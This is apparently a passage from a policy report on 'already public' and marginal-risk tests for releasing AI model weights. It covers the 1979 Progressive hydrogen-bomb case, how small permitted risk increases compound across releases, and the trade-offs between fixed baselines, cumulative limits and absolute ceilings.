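| Anthropic's marginal risk analysis | Other AI systems that pose similar risks | Anthropic, with extra approval if the analysis is central | The policy sets no separate test |
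| Google DeepMind's condition | Nothing, since rivals' weaker protocols may be enough | Google DeepMind | No |
| Meta's "uniquely enable" test | Another way to cause the same catastrophe | Meta | Unclear |
| SB 53's exclusion | Similar information from a source other than an AI model | The developer, subject to enforcement by the state | Perhaps, through "similar form" |
| US export exemption | The item itself, once somebody posts it | The person or company exporting it | Usually not, but it does for gun files |
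| EU code, lighter testing | A comparable model with acceptable risks | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Yes |
| EU code, security exemption | A more capable model with public weights | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | No |

Rules based only on whether something is public can miss large differences in who can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility, which also depends on cost and on how easy and useful the model is to work with. In early 2025, far more people could download Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model than run it, because running it locally required at least $200,000 worth of chips. Thinking Machines considered this kind of accessibility when it released Inkling, but none of the rules in the table specifies how much easier a model must be to use before it counts as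 a new danger.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 a US court had to decide whether the government could stop someone from compiling public facts. Howard Morland had written an article for The Progressive, a monthly magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and said he had worked it out from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which can treat information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private citizen works it out.

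The magazine argued that the information was already public. The government replied that some of it was not, and that it could restrict even public facts if they became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the article in March. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a bomb would take enormous resources, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a weapon sooner. In terms of the marginal risk formula, he thought the article could raise the chance of success for someone who already had the resources. He also took into account that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly banning it would restrict free speech.

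In May, a researcher for the magazine's side found reports on weapon design on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The government said officials had declassified them by mistake, and Warren kept the ban in place. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had assembled similar information. The government dropped its case the next day, and The Progressive published Morland's article in November.

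The government dropped the case because an equivalent had appeared, so the magazine won in practice, but no appeals court ruled on whether the government can ban a compilation of public facts. The ban had delayed Morland's article by about six months, but the dispute also prompted Hansen to write the letter that ended it. How well the case supports the "already public" argument depends on which stage a publisher cites. Before September the magazine was relying on scattered sources and the judge rejected its argument, but afterwards it could point to a finished equivalent in a newspaper.

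### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule allows any release that is at most 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already public. If the danger starts at 100, the first release can raise it to 105 and the second to about 110. Fifteen releases can raise it to 100 × 1.05¹⁵, or about 208, so the danger can double even though every release complies with the rule. The increases also grow, from 5 points for the first release to 9.9 for the fifteenth.

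The fifteen releases could come from fifteen companies, none of which did anything unusual. NTIA uses a similar comparison to define marginal risk, counting only the risks that future open weights add to those of weights already released. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a model's release. By then, that model would be part of the baseline for the next one.

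In practice the steps could be larger than 5%, because tests often can't detect differences bigger than that. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could not rule out a 40% increase in novices' success. If each new model were 20% more dangerous than the last and each developer reported no significant difference, the danger would double after four releases.

### Fixed baselines, cumulative limits and ceilings

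A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 tools or the 2023 models that Anthropic uses for some threats, shows the total increase. If developers measured every release against the original 100 and could go no higher than 120, the fourth release in the example would fail because it would reach about 122. Without such a limit, a developer could report a doubling since 2021 and release the model anyway. As the baseline ages, it also becomes a poorer guide to what one more release would add, so developers still need to compare each model with existing ones, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

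A cumulative limit would apply to the combined effect of different releases. Several models can together increase harm even if none is much more capable than the rest. One might be cheaper to run, another easier to install and a third better at handling audio. If each added 8 points by attracting different misusers, the three would add 24 points and exceed an allowance of 20, even though each looked minor alone. A company could apply such a limit to its own releases. An industry-wide limit would require a regulator to keep the count and decide who may use the allowance, since otherwise the first companies to release would use it all.

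An absolute ceiling bars a developer from releasing anything above a set level of danger, whatever is already public. A ceiling of 150 would stop the ninth release in the example, at about 155. Anthropic's former promise to keep risks below acceptable levels was a ceiling of this kind. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose that open-weight releases depend on demonstrated safety rather than precedent. It is hard to choose a ceiling and to measure danger against it. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their thresholds mostly in words such as "meaningful" or "significantly", which leave room for a company under commercial pressure to decide that its model falls just short.

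### If a rival has already released

The main objection to a ceiling is that one developer's restraint may achieve nothing. Suppose the ceiling is 150 and a rival publishes weights at 160. If a developer with a model at 155 obeys the ceiling, misusers would use the rival's more dangerous model instead. If that model is just as easy to get and run, the developer's restraint prevents almost no harm and deprives honest users of another option.

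Anthropic made a broader version of this objection when it changed its policy. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible, but it also favours a company that wants to keep selling its models, so the requirement to publish the comparison with competitors and get extra approval is important.

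The objection applies to a developer acting alone. A law could also have stopped the model at 160, if it applied to that model's developer. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous for open release. They see this as a reason for common standards, but under the "already public" argument it is a reason for the cautious company to publish too.

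A compromise would keep the ceiling but let a developer exceed it to match a model that is already public. The new model would have to be no more dangerous than the existing one and no easier to misuse, with no 5% margin. If developers could measure this perfectly, the exception would never raise the maximum danger. The developer should have to prove that the new model meets both conditions, because a weak test would in effect restore the margin. Even then, a single model at 160 would allow any number of others up to 160.
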